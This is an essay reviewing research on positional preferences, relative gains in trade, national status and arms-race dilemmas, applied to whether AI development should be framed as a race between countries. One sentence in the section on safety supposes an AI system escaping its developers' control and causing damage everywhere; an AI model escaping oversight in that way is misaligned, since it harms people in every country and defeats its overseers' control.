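In the earlier example, a person's own country scores 80 and its rival 90 in outcome A, 60 and 30 in outcome B, and 5 each in outcome C, the catastrophe. The person prefers B to A when *γ* is above one third, and prefers C to A only when *γ* is above about 0.88.

If people felt about their country's score as they do about income, the threshold for B would be well within the ordinary range. In the survey by Mageli and colleagues, the threshold was exactly one third, and 38 per cent passed it when comparing themselves with society. Between 43 and 52 per cent of the Costa Rican students would have passed it, and more than half of the Swedes chose rank even when that required a *γ* of 0.5. Applying these results to countries is a big assumption, since wanting one's country to be ahead may be quite different from wanting a bigger salary than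 the neighbours.

The average estimates also imply that people would accept some risk of catastrophe. Someone with the Costa Rican average of 0.40 values A at 44, B at 48 and C at 3. If they judge a gamble by its average value, they will accept up to a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe to get B instead of A. Someone with the Swedish average of 0.56 will accept up to 33 per cent.

Very few people would knowingly choose C over A, but the survey answers alone do not show this. Many of the 31 per cent of Costa Rican students with a *γ* above 0.83 might also be above 0.88, and the formula implies that those students would prefer catastrophe.

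There are good reasons not to take their answers so literally. In the last three questions, the grandchild in society B earned less than the average, so these students kept choosing B even when it meant much less income and no lead. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some respondents followed a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status. The stakes were also limited. Even in the last question, the grandchild lost only a third of their income, whereas a country that fell from 80 to 5 would lose almost everything it has. The formula treats each lost point as equally bad, however few are left.

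Economists also use a version of the formula in which people care about the ratio between what they have and what others have, so that *U* = *x*/*y*<sup>*γ*</sup>. In this version, a person prefers victory (B) to shared gains (A) once *γ* exceeds 0.26, but prefers catastrophe (C) to shared gains only once *γ* exceeds 0.96. The gap between the two thresholds is even wider here, so a moderate positional preference can make a person choose victory over shared gains without making catastrophe acceptable.

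### How far to trust the answers

At Harvard, swapping the order of the two worlds on the page moved the result by 18 percentage points, so many respondents cannot have had a firm preference before they read the question. This is a reason for caution about all these numbers. Greene and Nelson (2007), in *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals*, concluded from their own extensive surveys that answers depend on how the survey is designed and on what respondents know. They also argued that people's actual choices show that they care about real income, not relative income.

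Migration is the best-known example of a choice that could show how much people care about relative wealth. The essay *People barely care about relative income* points out that anyone who wants to be richer than the neighbours can move to a poorer area, but few people do so without another motive. Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, makes a similar argument about moves between rich and poor countries, but admits to having no data.

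The migration argument is weaker than it looks against a moderate positional preference. Suppose someone earns $50,000 in a country where others earn the same, and could earn $20,000 in a country where others earn $10,000. By the formula, moving is worthwhile only if *γ* is above 0.75 (30/40). People with a *γ* of 0.4 would stay even if moving were free and they had no friends to leave behind. Migration is better evidence against the extreme answers. If nearly a third of people had a *γ* above 0.83, moves to poorer places should be much more common than they are.

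In *Choosing Your Pond*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2017) studied a real choice in which people would pay less for rank. They surveyed 1,080 American medical students who were about to rank the hospitals where they wanted to train, usually for several years. Pay was almost the same everywhere, so a student would be relatively rich in some cities and relatively poor in others. On average, students would accept a cost of living about 0.9 per cent higher to move up one percentage point in the city's earnings ranking.

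Students who prefer a city with poorer residents might like something else about it. Bottan and Perez-Truglia therefore told each student where their salary would rank in each city, using figures from one of two official surveys, chosen at random. These random differences also affected students' choices, though the estimates were less precise. The average result combines students with partners, who preferred to be relatively rich, and single students, who preferred cities where others earned more, perhaps because they expected better dating prospects there. Overall, students cared more about a hospital's prestige and their careers than about their rank in the city.

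Positional preferences also seem to show up in data on happiness, not just in answers to hypothetical questions. In about 150,000 observations from a German survey between 1984 and 2009, Akay and Martinsson found that people were less satisfied with life when similar people earned more, holding their own income constant. Among people in their twenties, though, the relationship was often positive. Akay and Martinsson think young people may take their peers' success as a sign of what they will earn themselves.

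Behringer and colleagues checked whether the two-worlds question measures comparison. Germans who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank on every item except debt. This suggests that it does, but not that people value rank for its own sake, since they may want it for what it brings. In the United States, as Frank explains, schools tend to be better where houses are more expensive, so even parents who feel no envy have to keep up with other buyers to get their children into an average school. Somebody who earns twice as much as everyone else can buy the best house in town, even if general prices are the same as elsewhere. Similarly, a country may want better weapons than its rival's only to be safe. The formula gives all these people a high *γ*, although many of them would lose interest in rank if it stopped bringing them anything.

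### What kind of good is AI capability?

These surveys were about salaries, cars and holidays, so any conclusion about AI is an inference. Frank's comparison with arms races is a useful starting point. Relative position matters more for weapons than for wealth, because a country with weaker weapons than its rival may lose its independence, while a poorer country may feel some discomfort. AI that finds weaknesses in other countries' computer systems is like a weapon in this respect.

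AI that discovers drugs is more like health care. *Mea Culpa* reports that health and safety were among the least positional goods in a 2005 study by Solnick and Hemenway, and that Swedes were highly positional about cars but not about car safety. A patient cured of cancer has little reason to mind that patients abroad were cured sooner. Since the same model may be able to do both kinds of work, people can reasonably disagree about how positional AI capability is as a whole, but calling its development a race treats all of it as a weapon.

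The contrast between cars and car safety may also apply to AI development. If governments and companies compare how capable their models are more than how safe they are, each has a reason to move money and staff from safety to capability. When they all do this, the ranking stays the same and everyone's models are less safe.

The strength of this effect would depend on how differently people treat the two goods. In a critique of Frank, Kashdan and Klein question whether leisure and government activities are much less positional than the things he wants to tax. The Costa Rican results give them some support, since the average *γ* was only about 0.14 lower for insurance than for housing.

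Safety in AI also differs from an ordinary nonpositional good because one country's precautions can protect another. An AI system that escapes its developers' control in one country could do damage everywhere. So *γ* ought to be negative for safety, since even someone who cares only about their own country should want its rival's AI to be safer.

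## Wanting one's own country to gain more than another

The surveys about salaries, cars and holidays asked what people want for themselves or their families. Someone who would take a smaller salary to be richer than the neighbours might not mind if other countries overtook their own.

Solnick and Hemenway recount in *Is More Always Better?* that Richard Zeckhauser, an economist at Harvard, asked his class a question about American and Japanese incomes. The question applies the two-worlds choice to nations instead of individuals. An American who earns more than the neighbours may get a better house as a result, but gains no such advantage from earning more than people in Osaka. Japan was also an ally, and probably few Americans feared that it would use its wealth to coerce them. A student who wanted Americans to be richer than the Japanese, even if that meant lower American incomes, would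 therefore show something close to a pure positional preference.

One class of students doesn't represent a whole country well, and researchers can't tell from a single question why people answer as they do. Psychologists and political scientists have since run larger experiments, mostly about trade. They use the term "relative gains" for what one country gains from a policy compared with what another gains. Some theorists think governments must watch relative gains to keep their countries safe, but these experiments examine what ordinary citizens want.

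### Vladimir's choice

In an Eastern European fable, God offers a poor peasant called Vladimir one wish, but says his neighbour Ivan will get twice whatever Vladimir asks for. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. Psychologists call it Vladimir's choice when people accept less for their own group to widen its lead over another.

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed in 1971 that people may do this even for groups formed on trivial grounds. In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) tested it with groups that had a history of conflict. They asked 186 White undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles to imagine that the university was about to give money to student organisations, some with mostly White members and others with mostly minority members. Of these students, 176 picked one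 of seven ways to divide the money.

| White organisations ($ million) | Minority organisations ($ million) | White lead | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 11.4% |
| 17 | 21 | −4 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | −2 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | +2 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | +4 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 4.5% |

About 16 per cent of the students gave White organisations more than minority organisations, although this left the White organisations with at least $8 million less than they could have had. Fewer than 5 per cent chose the most extreme option, which gave White organisations $7 million and minority organisations $1 million.

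Each step down the table gives the White organisations $2 million less and the minority organisations $4 million less. By the formula *U* = *x* − *γy*, a step down increases *U* if *γ* is above 0.5, so everyone above that threshold should choose the bottom row and everyone below it the top row. But fewer than one in six students chose either. More than half chose equal amounts, as did many people when Mageli and colleagues let them choose equal incomes.

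At the same threshold of 0.5, more than half of the Swedes in Akay and Martinsson's data chose rank for a future relative's income. The students were much less willing to give up money to put one group ahead of another, but they could also choose equality, and many Americans would be ashamed to favour White organisations over minority ones. Favouring one's own country is much less shameful, so the experiment may understate how often people would make Vladimir's choice for a nation. But the choice cost the students no money of their own, because the sums were imaginary and would not have gone to them anyway.

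Sidanius and his co-authors mainly wanted to know who makes the choice. To measure social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups standing above others, they asked students to rate 16 statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups." They also measured zero-sum beliefs about ethnic groups with two statements, including one that better jobs for African Americans mean fewer good jobs for Whites.

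Students who scored higher on social dominance orientation or zero-sum belief leaned further towards Vladimir's choice, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.23 respectively. Both links held when the researchers analysed the measures together and controlled for gender and economic conservatism, but neither was strong. A student one standard deviation higher in social dominance orientation chose, on average, just under 0.4 of a row further down the table. How strongly students identified with their own ethnic group made no clear difference. Wanting one's group to be ahead therefore seems to have less to do with attachment to the group than with how a person thinks groups should relate to each other.

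### Jobs at home and jobs abroad

*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, by Mutz and Kim, moved from ethnic groups to countries with a survey experiment on trade. In December 2013, a random sample of the American population, 2,350 people in all, took part. Each person read about a trade policy that the United States was supposedly considering. In one version Americans gained jobs and people in the partner country lost them, in another the reverse happened, and in another both countries gained. The number of jobs varied from 1 to 1,000. Participants then rated their support for the policy on a four-point scale.

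Participants' average support was 69 per cent higher when Americans gained jobs than when Americans lost them. Only 22 per cent were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. Many people seem to have considered only whether Americans would win or lose, since changing the number of jobs had little effect on anyone's answer. The 22 per cent figure therefore probably doesn't show that most participants valued a foreign job at less than a thousandth of an American one, although taken literally it implies that.

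However, caring more about Americans than about foreigners is not a positional preference. A person who gave foreigners no weight would have a *γ* of zero and be indifferent to their gains and losses. To find out whether Americans wanted a lead, Mutz and Kim compared the two versions in which the United States gained jobs. The American gains were equal and the versions differed only in what happened to the partner, so respondents could favor a lead without giving up any American jobs.

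Average support in the two versions was 2.78 and 2.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people across the whole sample supported a policy that created American jobs and did not mind whether the partner gained or lost.

This average combined opposite reactions. Two or three months earlier, the same people had answered questions on social dominance orientation and on how trade affects jobs. Those below the median in social dominance orientation preferred the policy that helped both countries, while those above it preferred the policy that eliminated jobs in the partner country. People with what Mutz and Kim call a zero-sum perception of trade, who made up half the sample, also preferred that the partner lose.

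Social dominance orientation had a large effect at the extremes. Mutz and Kim's statistical model estimates that, among people without a zero-sum perception, a gain for the partner multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about six for someone at the bottom of the dominance scale and divided them by about five for someone at the top. (These figures assume a scale from 0 to 1, which the coefficients suggest.) A zero-sum perception lowered the odds by a further 44 per cent at any level of dominance.

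Zero-sum perception of trade and social dominance orientation are almost unrelated in this sample (correlation −0.03), so either one can lead people to the same answer. People who saw trade as zero-sum tended to be older, better educated and richer, while less educated men scored higher on social dominance orientation. Both groups leaned Republican, and Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when only the United States gained and less supportive when both countries gained.

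### A rival's loss as a sign of one's own gain

It is easy to see why someone who likes hierarchy would want a trading partner to lose. It is harder to see why a belief that trade is zero-sum would lead anyone to prefer a foreign loss, since everyone in these two groups had read that Americans would gain jobs.

Part of the answer may be that participants did not take the American gain as given. When Mutz and Kim checked what people had understood, those who had read that the partner would lose jobs thought the American gain was larger than did those who had read that both countries would gain. People apparently took the partner's loss as a sign that the American gain was real, or large. Someone who reasons this way may care only about American jobs, and not about whether the United States gains more than its partner.

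Mutz and Kim counted people as having a zero-sum perception if they said that trade helped employment in one country and hurt it in the other. Almost all of these people thought that the United States was the loser, so the measure also combines the belief that trade is zero-sum with the belief that one's own country is losing. Fewer than 1 per cent of the sample thought that trade helped American employment at the partners' expense, and only 11 per cent thought that it helped both. This pattern fits Roberts and Davidai's finding that people more readily believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at others' expense. Many of these participants therefore began with a grievance, and they may have welcomed a policy under which the other side bore the losses.

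Supporters of an AI agreement with China would face a similar difficulty. An American who hears that the agreement is good for both countries may conclude that it is less good for America than it sounds. Supporters would need to convince that person that the gains are real. Someone high in social dominance orientation might accept that the gains are real and still object to China's share.

### Gaining less and doing harm

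A trade policy that eliminates jobs in a partner country widens the American lead but also hurts people. If the average American likes the lead and dislikes the harm, the two reactions could cancel out, which would explain why Mutz and Kim found no difference in the whole sample.

In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, political scientists separated the two reactions in an online survey experiment with 1,733 Americans. Some participants read about a plan to remove limits on imports, which would make both Americans and the citizens of the partner country better off. Half of them also read that the partner's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. The partner was China for some participants and an unnamed "Country X" for others.

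Support fell by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when people learned that the Chinese would gain more. The fall for Country X was 0.29 points, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). These results are at best suggestive evidence for the researchers' conclusion that people mind a rival's larger gain more than a stranger's. Judging by the reported p-values, the 0.42-point difference between the two falls is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

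Other participants read about a plan to limit imports, which would help Americans and hurt the partner's citizens. Half of them also read that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. This information lowered support by 0.80 points when the partner was Country X and by 0.57 points when it was China, though it should have raised support among people who only wanted the biggest lead. Even during a trade war, Americans on average did not want to hurt the Chinese badly for a modest benefit to themselves.

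Participants also explained their answers in their own words. When the partner was China, those who had read about the larger losses were 16 percentage points more likely to mention concern for others and 16 points less likely to give self-interested reasons. Most of those who expressed concern said they did not want to harm people or make them suffer. Mentions of retaliation, which people might also have feared enough to produce the same fall in support, were no more common among those who had read about the larger losses. The researchers could not rule out that some participants objected because the plan would leave the world as a whole worse off.

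A positional preference with a fixed *γ* cannot produce both results, because disliking a larger Chinese gain requires a *γ* above zero and disliking a larger Chinese loss requires one below zero. People may well use different rules for gains and losses. They may also dislike inequality whichever side it favours, in which case they would object both to falling behind and to pulling far ahead by hurting someone.

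The experiment had no version in which both countries gained and the United States gained more, so we cannot use its results to distinguish a wish to be ahead from a wish not to fall behind. Americans content with equal gains and those content only with a lead would both have rated the plan lower on learning that China gained more. The distinction matters for AI because two countries that only want not to fall behind can agree to stay level, which would not satisfy countries that want to be ahead.

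### Which country is on the other side

Several experiments show that people's concern about relative gains depends on who the partner is. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that this concern varied with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia considered a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more likely to support it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Japan and China may have seemed more serious economic competitors. Military enmity can hardly explain the difference, since Japan was an American ally and Russia was not. Many people also followed other rules, such as equity, or considered relative gains when there were gains to share and absolute outcomes when there were losses.

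Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro varied the partner more systematically, using twelve scenarios that differed in how the gains were split, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans were most in favour of restricting trade when the United States gained less than a partner that was both rich and hostile. Someone worried about security would answer this way, because a rich enemy can turn its gains into weapons, but someone who resents rich rivals might too.

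*Asymmetrical fairness in trade preferences* (Sohn, 2023) reports experiments on a national sample in China in which people treated smaller and less developed economies more favourably in trade, even to China's disadvantage. They did so whether countries were sharing gains or losses. Chinese citizens therefore don't insist on relative gains against every country, but the United States is richer than China, so these experiments provide little evidence of how they would respond to an American lead.

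### Americans and Canadians

Americans' indifference to their partners might be common to people in general or more specific to Americans. In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee compared the American results with those from an identical 2016 experiment on 2,000 Canadians. Canadians also favored policies that benefited their own country, but less strongly. When Canada's gains were held constant, they preferred the policy that also created jobs abroad.

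Mutz and Lee attribute the difference to American enthusiasm for competition, which also appears in the World Values Survey. General support for trade cannot explain it, since Americans supported trade more than Canadians did when the partner lost jobs, but less when both sides gained. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of enthusiasm for competition, because Canada is smaller and depends more on trade, and the surveys were more than two years apart and recruited people differently. Zero-sum perceptions of trade were also much less common in Canada (27 per cent) than in the United States (50 per cent).

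Believing that trade moves jobs from one country to another evidently doesn't always make people want the other country to lose. Canadians who held this zero-sum belief still preferred the policy that helped both countries. Among Americans who held it, the policy that helped both was less popular than the one that hurt the partner. How much less popular is unclear, because Mutz and Kim describe the policy that hurt the partner as "far more attractive" to these Americans, whereas Mutz and Lee, using the same American data, found the policy that helped both only "slightly less desirable."

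Social dominance orientation also predicted different attitudes in the two countries. Americans high in it were less supportive than other Americans of policies that benefited both countries, which suggests that they resented the partner's gains. Canadians high in it supported such policies as much as other Canadians did, but were more willing to support one that cost the partner jobs. In Canada, the trait seems to reflect a lack of concern about harming the partner more than a wish to gain more than it.

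Empathy had similar effects in both countries. People with low empathy scores gave more support than people with high scores to the policy that hurt the partner, but the two groups responded alike when everyone gained. This fits the 2018 experiment, in which people showed concern for foreigners when a policy would hurt them. This pattern may also help explain a gap between men and women. Women generally support trade less than men, but Mutz and Lee found that they supported it more when both countries would benefit.

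### From trade to AI

If AI were like trade, most Americans would care a lot about how it affects Americans and little about how it affects an unnamed foreign country. The desire for the other country to do worse would be strongest among people high in social dominance orientation and people who think foreign gains are American losses. Americans mind a partner's larger gains most when that partner is a rich rival, as China is.

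Much would also depend on how a speaker describes the lead. In the earlier example, one's own country scores 80 and its rival 90 in outcome A, and they score 60 and 30 in outcome B. The formula uses only these final scores, but people also respond to whether somebody has lost something, which depends on the starting point.

| Both countries start at | A: change for own country and rival | B: change for own country and rival |
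|---|---|---|
| 20 | +60, +70 | +40, +10 |
| 50 | +30, +40 | +10, −20 |

If both countries start at 20, both gain in A and in B, but the rival gains more in A. Americans in the 2018 experiment disliked that kind of deal with China, so some people would probably lean towards B. If both start at 50, B helps one's own country a little by hurting the rival twice as much, and that kind of policy lost support even when the victims were Chinese.

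Calling AI competition a race may be persuasive partly because it makes trying to outdo another country sound milder. The loser of a race finishes later but doesn't have to get hurt. "Stay ahead of China in AI" could therefore appeal to people who would reject "make China poorer with AI," even if the policies and results were identical. This is a conjecture, since no trade experiment has tested these phrases, but it would be easy to test.

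Trade is an imperfect guide to attitudes about AI because its losses are limited. A country that does badly out of a trade deal loses some jobs and can renegotiate later. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he implies that the loser may not get another chance. Someone who is indifferent to a trading partner's jobs could still care a lot about a Chinese lead in AI, purely out of fear for their own country's safety. The trade results would then understate people's concern about relative position in AI, but this wouldn't show that any of the extra concern is positional.

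Lives are closer than jobs to what is at stake in AI. Mutz and Lee cite an experiment by Pratto and Glasford in which Americans valued American and foreign lives equally when the two nations' outcomes did not compete, but valued American lives more when they did. The number of lives made little difference, even when a great many enemy civilians would die. Calling AI a race could similarly make people care less about foreigners and respond too weakly to the scale of a disaster.

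Mutz and Kim's experiment and the 2018 one both used policies with certain outcomes, and neither included a policy under which both countries would lose. Someone who backs an AI race accepts some chance of outcome C, the catastrophe that ruins both countries, in return for a better chance of B. These experiments don't show how large a chance of C people would accept for the sake of their country's lead.

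## Status, and why leaders speak of a race

The trade experiments measured what ordinary citizens want their country to gain, but presidents and chief executives make most of the important decisions about AI. These leaders may also care about how the rest of the world regards them. Many political scientists think this concern for status has helped cause wars, so it could also drive competition over AI.

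### Status, power and wealth

In the *Introduction* (2017) to his book *Fighting for Status*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon explains that a country's status, or recognised rank, depends on the collective beliefs of the countries it competes with, including their beliefs about what the others believe. A country therefore cannot gain status on its own, as Steven Ward of Cornell University told a meeting at the US National Academies.

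Power and wealth don't depend on recognition in this way. A government that secretly had an AI system capable of shutting down a rival's electricity grid would be powerful, but it would gain no status until others found out. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Renshon's book that included Renshon himself, Barry O'Neill argued that countries exercise power through particular acts, such as threats and bribes, whereas a high-status country receives deference without doing anything specific.

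O'Neill's example of status without added power is a set of weapons that Vladimir Putin unveiled in March 2018, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. The United States had nothing like them, but neither country could defend itself against the other's existing missiles, so the new weapons did not change the strategic situation. O'Neill thinks Putin probably wanted them for prestige.

### Only one country can be first

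If ten countries are ranked from first to tenth, their ranks always add up to 55. A country that climbs from fifth to second pushes three others down by one place each. Even if all ten doubled their incomes or halved their death rates, the ranks would still add up to 55. Someone who cares about rank is therefore right to believe it is zero-sum.

This is strictly true only of rank in a single hierarchy. Status can also mean membership of a club, such as the great powers, and a club can admit new members without expelling old ones. MacDonald and Parent report in *The Status of Status in World Politics* that scholars disagree about which meaning matters more. O'Neill also objects that rank ignores the size of the gaps between countries. Renshon largely agrees, noting that in the Cold War the gap between the two superpowers was much smaller than the gap between the Soviet Union and the third-ranked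 country. If esteem comes in degrees, two countries can both gain some.

Countries can also seek status in many different hierarchies. Norway, for example, has sought it through humanitarian work, where military power counts for little. Calling AI development a race leaves out these complications and places every country in a single ranking with one first place.

### Three ways to gain status

The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko argue that a country dissatisfied with its status has three options. It can imitate higher-ranked countries in the hope of joining them (social mobility), try to beat them at what they do best (social competition), or seek recognition for something else (social creativity). They drew these strategies from social identity theory, which grew out of Henri Tajfel's research on how people favour their own groups.

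China's AI policy has elements of imitation, competition and social creativity. Imitation works only if higher-ranked countries let others in, which they have not always done. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke recount in The Wire China that a group of governments left Chinese institutions out of a network of AI safety institutes, and that Chinese experts launched a counterpart in February 2025 with their government's support. Xi Jinping had sounded more competitive in 2018, when he ordered China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). China's support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, looks more like social creativity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think it has earned the country good will abroad.

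All these policies also have ordinary economic motives, so they don't show that China is seeking status. The theory is better at classifying what a country has done than at predicting what it will do. Renshon notes that researchers have struggled to test predictions about which strategy a country will choose in world politics.

### The race to the Moon

The Moon race is probably the clearest case of two countries competing for prestige. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in April 1961. Eight days later, President John F. Kennedy asked his vice president in a memo whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win." A Moon landing suited this purpose because both countries would need a much larger rocket, which reduced the value of the Soviet head start. In November 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA,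 "I'm not that interested in space," and said the point was to beat the Soviets.

The rockets were related to military ones, but landing a person on the Moon brought an enormous audience and no obvious military advantage. Yet in September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, even though neither country would then have won the race.

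American politicians still use this history to interpret AI. Liu and Widder recount that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment." The comparison is imperfect because a country that fell far behind in AI might be in more danger, whereas the Soviet Union lost prestige when Americans landed on the Moon but was no less safe than before.

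### Do countries fight for status?

Renshon's theory is that countries fight for status when they receive less of it than they believe they deserve. To test it, he needed a measure of countries' status over nearly two centuries. Earlier researchers had counted the diplomats each country received. Renshon instead used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to diplomats from high-status countries.

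Suppose country X receives diplomats from three countries that each have a score of 1, while country Y receives them from only one country, which has a score of 5. If every country sends diplomats to the same number of places, X leads three to one in a simple count, but Y ranks higher under PageRank.

Renshon assumed that countries expect their status to match their military and industrial strength. A country's status deficit is the gap between its rank in strength and its rank in status, so a country that is third in strength and tenth in status has a deficit of seven places. He also assumed that countries mostly compare themselves with their peers, so he used a second algorithm to sort countries into communities based on who exchanged diplomats with whom, and measured deficits within each community.

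In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Renshon found that countries with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Starting a conflict also seemed to raise a country's status, which was higher five and ten years later. Joslyn Barnhart notes in the roundtable that starting a conflict raised a country's status almost as much as starting one and winning it.

These are correlations, and the measure gives some odd results. Robert Trager points out that it ranks Bavaria first in status in 1817 and England only fifth, although England had just helped to defeat Napoleon and Bavaria had barely taken part in the peace settlement. A rising power also acquires a status deficit whenever its strength grows faster than its diplomatic network, so it might start wars because it is getting stronger rather than because it feels slighted.

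The pattern is weakest among major powers, the countries that matter most for AI. Kathleen Powers observes in the same discussion that status deficits within a major power's community had no apparent effect on whether it started military disputes, and Renshon agreed that the link between dissatisfaction and war is stronger for small countries. Deficits also did not predict conflict before the First World War, when historians usually think governments were obsessed with prestige. Earlier studies had also disagreed, with some finding that status deficits went with more conflict and others finding no relationship or the opposite one. This research therefore gives little reason to expect a status deficit to push the United States or China, both major powers, into conflict.

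### Leaders in the laboratory

Renshon also studied how people behave when they fear losing status, which may be closer to America's position in AI. For *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), he recruited 77 people from a Harvard programme for senior officials, most of them high-ranking US government employees or military officers. He compared them with 64 adults from the Boston area who were similar in characteristics such as age and education. He randomly assigned participants to write about a situation at work in which they might lose status, one in which they might gain it, or a typical day.

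Everyone then played a game in which they fought for an island. Each player began with half the island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On each turn, they could stop and keep the money for their remaining soldiers, or spend up to 15 soldiers trying to capture the rest of the island. Capturing all of it would win them $200. Renshon had rigged the game so that players lost ground every turn, and nobody won the prize. The money they spent therefore measured their willingness to pursue a lost cause.

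People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Within that group, those with little authority at work wasted much more money than those with a lot of it. Without the threat to their status, people with little authority and people with a lot spent about the same.

Renshon concludes that fear of losing status makes people persist with failing plans and that power protects them from it. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. However, he couldn't assign power at random, so something else about powerful people might have protected them. The participants were also thinking about their own standing at work, and a president who is secure at home could still be anxious about the country's rank, or the other way round. Renshon suggests that leaders who believe their country is in decline may think like people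 with little power. If so, losing the lead in AI could make them keep racing even when it has become a bad idea.

### Do leaders think differently from everyone else?

If leaders and citizens respond to competition in the same way, surveys of the public are also evidence about leaders. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer, addresses the general question of how differently the two groups make decisions. Kertzer compared 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists tend to exaggerate the gap. Many differences in the groups' opinions come from their make-up, not from elites' expertise.

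Some of the exceptions have to do with feedback. Renshon cites research in which professional traders were at least as overconfident as lay people. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, were not overconfident. Leaders who judge a rival's intentions may wait decades to find out, so they probably learn less from their mistakes than forecasters do.

Leaders may also care more about hierarchy than most people do. In Renshon's experiment, people high in social dominance orientation spent more on the island after a threat to their status. Powers argues that historical leaders such as Kaiser Wilhelm II, whom Renshon describes as fixated on personal prestige, may have had the same trait. This is speculative, since the Kaiser's social dominance orientation was never measured. None of these experiments was about AI, so they support only a rough presumption that the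 same influences affect officials and voters.

### Status or security?

The main objection to status as an explanation is that leaders who want security often say the same things as leaders who want prestige. On 24 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers." Renshon reads this as mostly a concern for status. Jack Levy thinks Sazonov feared a reputation for weakness, which would have encouraged other countries to challenge Russia and shifted the balance of power against it. Levy points out that in a report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov said little about honour and wrote about preventing Austria from dominating the Balkans.

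One reply is to look for cases in which the two motives would lead to different actions. In 1905 and 1911 Germany risked war over Morocco, a country it had no interest in acquiring. Barnhart agrees with Renshon that German leaders wanted Britain and France to treat Germany as a world power. Some scholars also attribute purchases of aircraft carriers to status, since several of the buyers have little strategic need for them. But in 1911 and 1912 German leaders gave up their naval race with Britain because it cost too much, so Levy sees them as unwilling to fight for status.

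Another reply is that the motives are compatible. High status makes other countries more likely to defer, which is useful even to a government that cares only about safety or trade. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any policy can then count as seeking status. Some estimates of how much status matters are hard to believe. Richard Ned Lebow attributed 58 per cent of wars to status and only 18 per cent to security, and even Renshon suggests that sympathetic readers might doubt these figures.

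How secretive a government is about its AI could help show whether it wants status or security. A government that wanted status would announce its best systems and pay for impressive demonstrations, while one worried about security would have more reason to hide its capabilities, though it might reveal some to deter an attack. Boasting about a lead is therefore weak evidence of a wish for status. Spending heavily on a feat that impresses the world but has little practical use, as Kennedy did, would be stronger evidence.

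### When both sides would rather stop

Two countries can also end up in an arms race that neither wants. Researchers during the Cold War usually explained this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by arming but both lose if both arm, as on the positional treadmill. The psychologist Scott Plous (1985) thought this misdescribed what the superpowers wanted, and in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* he proposed a "perceptual dilemma" instead. In this dilemma, each side most wants both to disarm and most fears disarming alone, but believes the other would most like to be the only one with weapons.

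The table shows the difference with made-up values from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome | Own value in a prisoner's dilemma | Own value in a perceptual dilemma | What one thinks the rival's value is in a perceptual dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Only one's own side arms | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival arms | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival disarms, a side gets 4 points by arming and 3 by disarming. If the rival arms, that side gets 2 points by arming and 1 by disarming. Arming is therefore better by one point whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival's intentions can't make disarming the better choice.

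In the perceptual dilemma, the best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival will disarm, disarming is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarming is better when *p* is above one half. But each side thinks the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and will arm regardless, so it puts *p* near zero and arms too. The rival then concludes from the new weapons that its fear was justified.

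Plous surveyed US senators and people chosen to stand in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public declarations by both countries. He concluded that each side misjudged what the other wanted. In a later article, *The Nuclear Arms Race*, he added surveys of Australian and Israeli members of parliament, who estimated what Soviet and American leaders preferred. He argued that their answers also fitted the perceptual dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma.

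Plous's evidence is suggestive, but people have good reason to call themselves peaceful. A senator who secretly wanted America to be the only nuclear power would probably not say so in a survey, and a country in a real prisoner's dilemma would also claim to want mutual disarmament. The stand-ins for Soviet leaders might have been wrong about what those leaders wanted. Australian and Israeli politicians had less reason to give flattering answers, but they were guessing about other people's wishes.

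Actions that require some sacrifice from a government are better evidence than its words. To provide such evidence, Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps. These steps can raise *p* above the threshold in a perceptual dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would take advantage of them until they ended.

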